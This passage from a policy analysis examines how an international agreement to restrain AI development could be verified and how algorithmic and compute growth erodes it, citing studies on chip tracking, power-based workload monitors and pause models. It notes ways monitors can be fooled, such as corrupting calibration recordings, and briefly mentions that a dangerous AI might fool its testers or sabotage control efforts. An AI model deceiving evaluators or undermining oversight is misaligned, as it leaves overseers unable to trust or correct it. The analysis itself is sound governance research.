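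Researchers can also misclassify cases. In 1985, one could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Some successes may also go uncounted, since people rarely write histories of projects that a cautious scientist quietly dropped.

The sample shows that restraint can last for several decades, even between enemies and even for technologies with large benefits. This is enough to reject the claim that human choices make no difference to which technologies people develop and when. It doesn't establish how likely restraint on AI would be to work, and the six cases differ from AI in important ways.

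| Case | What AI has in common with it | What is different about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Rival superpowers, and large sites that satellites can see | A photograph doesn't show what a data centre is computing, and one breach might be decisive |
| Nuclear tests | A ban could apply above a set size | A training run sends no shock wave across borders |
| Nuclear proliferation | Scarce equipment, civilian uses, and methods that become more efficient | A finished model can be copied, and there is no agreed measure of what is dangerous |
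| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large companies and a danger to everyone | No cheap substitute offers all the benefits |
| Biological weapons | Civilian and forbidden work look alike, and insiders may be the best source of evidence | The commercial rewards are far greater, but the largest projects need more visible facilities |
| Edited embryos | A research community that could refuse to take part | A large industry already exists, and the benefits arrive in months instead of a generation |

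AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could work as well in a field where many people have already invested their careers. It also points out that most earlier technologies did harm roughly in proportion to how much people built. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that prevents nine plants out of ten prevents most of the harm. But if one superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine projects out of ten might only delay the catastrophe.

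## How technology can make restraint easier to agree and check

If one hidden AI project could cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to find nearly every project large enough to cause one. Satellites helped earlier inspectors count missile silos, and seismometers helped them detect nuclear explosions. Inspectors of an AI agreement would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are computing, and no single device can show all of this.

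### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory these processors need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from these factories to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, and for now nobody could build a replacement factory in secret.

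Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites.

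Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

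How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them could break the strictest limit in three days but would need about eight years to break the loosest.

### Checking where chips are

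A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective but new. They estimate the cost at under 1 million dollars for the software and 2.5 to 12.5 million a year for the servers. The method can't locate chips that are in transit or in a warehouse, and someone who took over one of the servers could fake the measurements.

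Engineers have built a rough version of chip tracking for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The chip industry's trade group nevertheless called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to that group, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says the company's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

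The act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the American government if they suspect that chips have reached forbidden users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but it was not yet law. The act is meant to keep chips out of China. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement, though China would presumably want servers that no American company controls.

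Inspectors could also pick chips at random and require the owner to deliver them within a day or two. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. The owner might still send a different chip with a false serial number in place of a missing one.

Visiting data centres is an established way to check compliance, but visits are expensive and a cheat can stage them. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work instead of just reading labels. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now generate convincing fake footage, so auditors would have to ask staff to do unexpected things on camera.

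### Checking what chips compute

Even when inspectors know where every chip is, they need to tell permitted work from forbidden training. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that makes short digital fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and a secure facility reruns the corresponding work to see whether it produces the same data. The inspectors never see the data. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

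This device would make it hard to get a forbidden model out of the building, though it wouldn't stop anyone from training one. It works only if guards ensure that no other cable or transmitter connects the building to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a different approach, in which inspectors monitor how much current a chip draws. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He trained a program to recognize permitted activity, such as answering users' questions or sitting idle, and to flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training, including training disguised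 in five ways. When the chip switched between permitted activity and hidden training, the program detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

One false alarm isn't enough to establish a reliable rate. But if each of the 100,000 chips in a data centre produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. They might be able to ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

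A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings the monitor learns from. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level could completely hide one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test of the equipment would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to control the chip closely while making the recordings.

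Some hardware could limit what chips do instead of only reporting it. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or inspectors could slow the connections between chips. Slower connections would mainly hinder large training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, because chips can answer users' questions with much less communication. Cryptographic proofs might one day show how a developer trained a model without revealing the model itself, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that they still require too much computation and are too difficult to use in routine training of large models.

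| Method | What it shows | What it can miss | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips and their buyers | Chips already sold | Possible with the few manufacturers' cooperation |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | In use |
| Timed messages to chips | Rough location | Chips in storage, faked delays | Prototype, with a commercial version under development |
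| Visits | Which machines are present | Skilful dummies and unknown sites | In use, but expensive |
| Current sensors | Work that differs from the declared kind | Training hidden by corrupted recordings | Test on one chip |
| Network fingerprints | Data entering and leaving | Forbidden work that stays inside | Design only |
| Licences and slower connections | Nothing by themselves, but they limit use | Chips without the feature | Mostly proposals |
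| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and intentions | Small, loyal teams | Available with little preparation |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, favour using several independent methods, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. They expect determined states to get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, but think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a large run at a known site, but much less convincing for a site the inspectors don't know about.

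### Tools for understanding and bargaining

Verification is useful only if governments want an agreement and can settle its terms. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, argues that AI could help with both. Its argument draws heavily on *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an article by the research organisation Forethought.

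Some of the proposed tools would help people judge what is true and what is likely to happen. An AI forecaster, for instance, might estimate how a limit on training would affect the chance of an accident or the size of one country's lead. If two governments trusted its record, they might come to agree about the danger. This could matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where each side will hold back if it believes the other will. But people learn to trust a forecaster when it has been right many times about events that happen often, and no forecaster can build up such a record for catastrophes caused by superintelligence.

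Other tools would help rivals find terms. AI could draft a treaty, compare thousands of versions and look for one that both sides prefer to no deal. It could also act as a mediator. Suppose one government would accept a pause of up to 18 months and another needs at least 12, but neither will admit this for fear of weakening its position. Each could tell the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator could suggest 15 months without revealing either one. However, each government would have a reason to lie to the mediator, just as it does to its rival, because it might get better terms.

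*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups, with a language model as mediator. Each person wrote an opinion, the model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and the members criticised the leading draft so that the model could revise it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process.

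This is encouraging, but 56 percent is only slightly better than an even split, and the participants had little to lose by agreeing, since they did not have to disarm or trust an enemy to keep a promise. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that wars often happen because leaders can't share information or make reliable commitments. A mediator may help leaders share information, but governments still need inspections and a response to cheating to make commitments reliable.

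Structured transparency, as 80,000 Hours calls it, may be more promising. It lets one party check a single fact without learning anything else. Coe and Vaynman found that states often reject inspections because inspections would expose military secrets. If an AI system could search a company's records, report only whether they showed a forbidden training run and then delete its copy, a government might accept a search it would never allow a foreign official to make. Both sides would have to be sure that the system's reports were true and that it leaked nothing.

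The speed of technological change is another reason to want such tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They want people to build, test and adopt AI tools for making deals before the acceleration begins, but they doubt that even superintelligent advisers would let human decisions keep up.

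Governments have so far made little use of much simpler tools, and better software would not have removed two obstacles between the United States and China. Their channel for reporting serious AI incidents was still not working in November, and they relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government has explained how its pledge on military AI would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

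### Cheaper enforcement and its price

Fast monitoring gives the other parties more time to respond. If a forbidden project would give its owner a decisive lead after six months, inspectors who discover it after five months leave their governments one month to act, while a sensor that detects it on the first day leaves them almost six. Governments still have to decide how to use that time.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want countries to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They think even people who don't want a halt now should want the ability to impose one later. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon.

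The objection is that governments could use such a system for other purposes. Whoever can switch off a country's chips can threaten its companies, hospitals and army. A regime that can see what every data centre is doing might use that knowledge to find dissidents or cripple political rivals. If one authority held this power everywhere, it would pose the same danger as Bostrom's plan for global surveillance.

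An AI agreement could be much narrower than that plan, because inspectors would watch buildings full of specialised chips rather than everyone's daily life. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would stop one government from switching off a rival's chips but might also let a government block action against itself.

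However, the narrow version may not be enough. Under one proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, monitoring starts at just 16 H100s, which a university department could own. Some proposals also include tracking where AI researchers work, because a group of experts who suddenly leave their jobs may have joined a secret project. Stopping smaller projects requires more monitoring of people, in addition to machines.

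Barnett and Scher rate the risk that a halt would lock in bad values or a lasting dictatorship as medium. They give the same rating to light regulation and to a world where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but they rate the risk as high for an American government project that races for control. These are the judgments of two people who favour a halt, but the comparison is fair, because a government that won a race to superintelligence might gain far more power over everyone else than a committee of inspectors would have. The surveillance objection is a good reason to limit what inspectors may see and who may act on it, but it doesn't show that racing is safer for liberty.

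### Four conditions for progress to help

Technological progress will raise coordination capacity by these routes only if the tools work, rivals adopt them, they help agreement more than evasion, and they arrive in time. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, and partial success could still be useful, but a good prototype meets at most one of the conditions.

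The evidence that these tools work is strongest for locating chips and watching known data centres, and weakest for finding small hidden sites. Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier two-player example, a 15 percent chance of detection was enough, provided the other side still had time to respond. If three independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is about 88 percent. That figure doesn't hold if one corrupt official could disable all three, or if the violation happens at a site where inspectors have installed nothing.

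Adoption looks harder. The Chip Security Act suggests that Congress may be willing to force an American company to track its products, but the act targets China rather than enlisting it as a partner. Chinese officials may see chip tracking as a weapon, and each side would suspect a mediator or monitor built by the other. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Rivals could also develop the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites American and Soviet work on verification as a precedent, but warns that such cooperation carries its own risks.

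Many of these tools would also help cheaters. A company could use a program that finds suspicious patterns in its records to learn which patterns to remove. In two earlier studies that Kimpson cites, monitors that had learned from examples of forbidden training usually identified it well, but detection fell in some cases to between 43 and 88 percent when the training was disguised in ways the examples didn't include.

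80,000 Hours expects tools for understanding and cooperation to do more good than harm, because it thinks most bad decisions come from confusion or failed coordination, not malice. This is a reasonable guess about ordinary politics, but it is less reassuring for a treaty, since verification exists to catch the few parties who understand the rules and want to break them. 80,000 Hours also accepts that better forecasting or negotiation could help a small group seize power, so it wants many institutions to have access to the tools.

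Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that governments could introduce within about a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre is feasible in under two years. The more ambitious devices may take longer, and governments can be slow to adopt even finished technology. 80,000 Hours notes that the science behind Covid's mRNA vaccines had existed since the mid-2000s, but people received them only in late 2020. It also expects companies to build forecasting tools for financial traders long before anyone builds them for treaty negotiators, so it wants a few hundred people to work on the neglected tools.

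Governments could start an agreement before all the monitoring technology is ready, using visits, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, and add sensors as engineers finish them. The early period would be the riskiest because cheating would be easiest then. Each side might accept that risk if a hidden project would take a long time to produce a decisive advantage.

### Using AI to restrain AI

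Much of this help would come from AI, the technology the agreement restrains. If governments stop developing AI too early, they may lack good tools for keeping the agreement, but if they wait for better tools, they may build something dangerous first.

A stop would also slow the safety research meant to justify it if that research needs powerful systems to study and to help with the work, as Bostrom's case for a late pause assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that supporters of racing often use this argument too. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher at about human level and use it to make stronger systems safe.

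In two essays from 2025, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* and *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks how well a civilisation can handle advanced AI depends on three abilities: developing new levels of AI capability safely (safety progress), measuring and forecasting the danger of going further (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). These support each other, since good evaluation shows when to stop, and stopping gives safety researchers time.

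Carlsmith argues that people should use AI to do safety research, test other models and help governments negotiate and monitor agreements. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help enormously but, given the precautions around them, still too weak to overpower humanity. The world could use restraint to stay at that level for as long as possible while AI systems do this work.

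The usual reply is that nobody can reliably tell where this level is. Capability has no agreed scale, and different abilities arrive at different times, so a model might learn to break into computers before it can do useful safety research. The level could also shift after everyone had agreed to stop, as developers improved existing models. Worse, a dangerous system might fool its testers, as Häggström warns, or secretly sabotage the projects meant to control it. Carlsmith takes failed evaluations and sabotage seriously, and he presents the sweet spot as a goal that people can't count on reaching.

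A hypothetical example shows the difficulty of making AI useful enough without making it dangerous. Suppose AI becomes useful enough at 40 points on some scale and dangerous at 60, and that developers' results vary around their target with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they aim for 50, they have a 16 percent chance of exceeding 60. If they aim for 45, this chance falls to 7 percent, but the chance that their system is too weak to help rises from 16 to 31 percent. In reality, developers wouldn't know either threshold, and AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough.

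This is a strong objection to building more powerful AI in order to restrain it later, but a weaker one to stopping at the level developers have already reached. Governments would then need to be confident only that existing systems were on the safe side of the line, and they could draw on experience with those systems as well as tests. That experience wouldn't rule out hidden dangers, but it is better evidence than a forecast about a system nobody has built.

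Existing technology may also be enough for much of the work. Timed messages to chips don't require AI, and Kimpson's monitor uses a simple statistical method from 2008. Present-day AI can help inspectors search documents. The superhuman forecasters and mediators are the tools most likely to need stronger AI, and they have the least evidence behind them.

Barnett and Scher's off switch partly avoids the problem, since governments could build it now without agreeing on where to stop. They would still have to decide when to use it. If leading developers are only a few months apart, each government will be tempted to wait until its own developers have made one more advance.

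## How technical progress weakens an agreement over time

An agreement that inspectors can enforce in its first year may be much harder to enforce in its tenth. The stock of chips keeps growing, researchers learn to train an equally capable model with less compute, and methods that only a few laboratories once knew become widely known. Each change makes secret cheating easier.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites frontier AI's heavy dependence on compute as a reason to think restraint is feasible, but it is unclear how long that dependence will last.

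### How a fixed limit loses its force

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. At the rough speed used earlier, a single H100 chip would need about 79 years to perform that many. But if better algorithms triple efficiency every year, then after n years it takes only 10^24 / 3^n operations to match a model trained at the limit today. After ten years, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the factor is 6^10, or about 60 million.

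| Years after the treaty | Time on one H100, threefold yearly gain | Time on one H100, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 years | 79 years |
| 2 | 8.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10 | 12 hours | 41 seconds |

No inspector could find a forbidden training run that takes one chip half a day. Technical progress also means that a training run just under the legal limit produces a better model every year.

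Growth in compute adds to the problem. Companies will want more chips to serve customers with existing models, and a cheater could divert some of those chips to training. If the world's compute doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years, and 1 percent of the new stock will equal 16 percent of the old one. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a cheater with a fixed share of the world's chips can do 12 times as much with them each year.

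Knowledge also spreads from the leading developers to everyone else. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks Chinese laboratories recover about half the gap through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also buy datasets for far less a few months after American laboratories first used them, read about methods that others have proven, or steal secrets. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' detailed reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find workarounds.

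A pause by the leaders would gradually cut off this supply, since there would be no new models to copy. But nobody could take back the methods that had already spread, and more groups could use them as chips became cheaper.

*The Closing Window* (2026) lists further changes that could make restraint harder. Developers might learn to train a model across many small sites, or chip production might spread beyond the few factories that now dominate it. The paper rates both changes as difficult to reverse. It rates a new way of building AI, or the release of AI models that can operate on their own, as almost impossible to reverse. These problems also make each other worse. For example, more efficient algorithms are more dangerous if many chips are already outside the inspectors' control.

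### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate is close to a well-known estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

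The sixfold rate is just above that range, but the range covers only the initial training of a model. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after training triple efficiency each year. If the two gains multiply, the total would be more than eightfold a year.

A small hidden project might gain much less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and surveyed research on others. Together, these innovations could explain a gain of less than 100 times over the same period, compared with about 22,000 times in the earlier estimate. Further experiments suggested that much of the difference came from innovations that save far more compute in large models than in small ones. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

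This matters for an agreement because a 100-fold gain in eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a small run would fall about 66-fold in ten years instead of 59,000-fold, and a run that would take 79 years on one H100 today would still take more than a year. However, this is an inference from past innovations, and the next important one may help small models too.

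Nobody has observed AI research under a long pause, so we can only guess whether these gains would continue. They would probably slow. Researchers usually need to test an idea at large scale to know whether it works there, and companies would have less reason to fund methods they couldn't use. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods faster. Laboratories under a strict agreement would have very little compute for experiments.

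Technical progress probably wouldn't stop under an agreement. People could still develop theories and test them on small models, and existing AI systems could help. Developers could also get better performance from the models they already have. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines how they can substitute inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions, for training compute. A limit on training runs doesn't prevent a model from performing better by spending longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* predicts that hardware controls will become more important as this substitution becomes more efficient.

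### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what growth in compute could do to an agreement between two rival countries. One leads and the other follows. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. If G is the gap in capability, the follower's speed is

a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, diffusion slows down because the follower has less and less left to learn. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

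T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the follower is six months behind and diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much to its progress as its own research does. The formula then gives 12 months. A leader can therefore stop for about twice as long as its lead suggests before the follower overtakes it.

Gan inferred how much progress comes from diffusion rather than measuring it. He took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In his full model, where research accelerates, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. With the simpler formula, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

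If both countries pause, neither learns anything new from the other's frontier, so the gap in capability stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. In his model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.61 after a year, and 5.74 after two years.

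The leader has to discover a breach and restart its own programme within these catch-up times. If restarting takes two months, it has two months less than the catch-up time to discover the breach. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme is fast enough when the pause begins, but a year later it would find the programme only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

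### Two conditions on monitoring

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. In his example, which uses illustrative values, each country receives 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the agreement and gets away with it, it receives 3.2, while the country that keeps waiting receives 0.6. A country that discovers a breach in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth more to it than waiting, and both countries then receive 1.0.

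First, monitoring must deter cheating. If q is the chance of discovery within the response window, keeping the agreement yields 2.5 and cheating yields an expected 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when q is 32 percent or more. If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

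The second condition is that each country still prefers the agreement after paying for monitoring. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from avoiding a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times m. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. This is 0.383/0.056, calculated with unrounded figures. The table shows how the cost of deterrence rises during the pause.

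| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from avoiding a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than either country would pay. In the earlier two-player example, a 15 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating because the example left out the cost of monitoring and assumed there was enough time to respond.

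At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping this chance below 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which governments would refuse to pay for even on the first day. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

### How much the date depends on assumptions

The result depends heavily on a few numbers. Gan alters one assumption at a time and reports how the last month in which the countries would cooperate changes.

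| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

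At half the cost, the limit is 31.8 months because Gan's proposed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Equal compute is a worrying case because governments usually want to negotiate as equals. Even at the start of the agreement, a follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring could save the agreement, since it would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months.

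Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also chose the cost of monitoring and the chance of catastrophe under each outcome. He assumes that rivals would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that response time also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

Gan's example also assumes that a temporary lead can make a breach decisive. A follower that secretly cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. The breach is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable even to a follower that doesn't finish first, perhaps because the follower could use it to threaten the leader.

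Cooperation also depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. When Gan uses the much higher risks from his takeoff scenario, where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather accept defeat than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

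The model omits what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, which is that inspections can expose military secrets. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In his example, the two countries never cooperate if the cost of monitoring rises from 27 to more than 47, so harm from exposed secrets that added about three-quarters to the cost would be enough to prevent an agreement.

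Gan also leaves out the discovery of better algorithms during the pause. If algorithms improved threefold a year and this had the same effect as adding chips, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. That is closer to the case where compute doubles every three months and cooperation ends at month 10.9. The dates are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. The more reliable conclusion is that a steady gap in capability is not enough to keep an agreement stable if the parties' ability to break it keeps growing.

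### Three designs for a long agreement

Three recent proposals address this erosion. One would restrict training and research, another would stop companies from making chips that can train models, and the third would allow AI to keep advancing under joint control before pausing it.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue | Intended length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Use of existing AI and small training runs | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
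| Hardwired pause | Production of chips suited to training | Use of approved models on new chips | About ten years |
| Plan A | Frontier development from 2035 | Regulated development before 2035, and safety research | Until 2040 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

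These limits are strict enough to prohibit training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again from scratch, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and partly because they expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect.

The parties could also lower the limit later, but this would not work for long. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years. After ten years, they would have to ban runs that one H100 could finish in half a day. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, including work on better algorithms and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to look for violations.

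The main objection to a ban on research is that research is much harder to police than chips. A scientist can develop an algorithm on a laptop, and work that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also help someone build superintelligence. Scher acknowledges this difficulty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. A ban could also drive away honest researchers while dishonest ones worked in secret. But it could still be useful without stopping every discovery. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed for a forbidden training run would fall about 58-fold in ten years instead of 59,000-fold.

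Scher and colleagues think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that later advances could weaken it. They list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, exposure of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider these better than a race to superintelligence.

The hardwired pause, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, relies less on controlling ideas. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but lack the operations needed for training. Some of these chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits. In Mint, three of the researchers argue that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Companies might also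 accept it more easily because they could keep selling access to their models.

This design addresses the growth in compute that shortens Gan's response window. If all new chips were inference-only, the compute available for a secret training run would stop growing. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink as the pause went on. It would also be longer than 12 months from the start, because that figure is based on the follower's compute growing while it catches up. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would strengthen control over factories as the compute needed for a violation falls.

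The main objection concerns the chips that already exist. William Fithian, a statistician who co-wrote the proposal, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A project of that size would be hard to hide. But if training became three times as efficient each year, about 400 chips could do the same work in the same time after five years, and two chips could after ten. Even a run a hundred times larger than Astra's would need only about 170 chips after ten years.

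The researchers propose finding and registering the existing chips, then phasing them out as inference-only chips become available. Fithian expects tax records to help, since a business that spends $10 million on computers wants to deduct the cost. They would help much less if a government were hiding the chips. Success depends on how quickly the old chips disappear compared with how quickly algorithms improve. The proposal would also give the owners of approved models great market power, because new competitors could not train their own.

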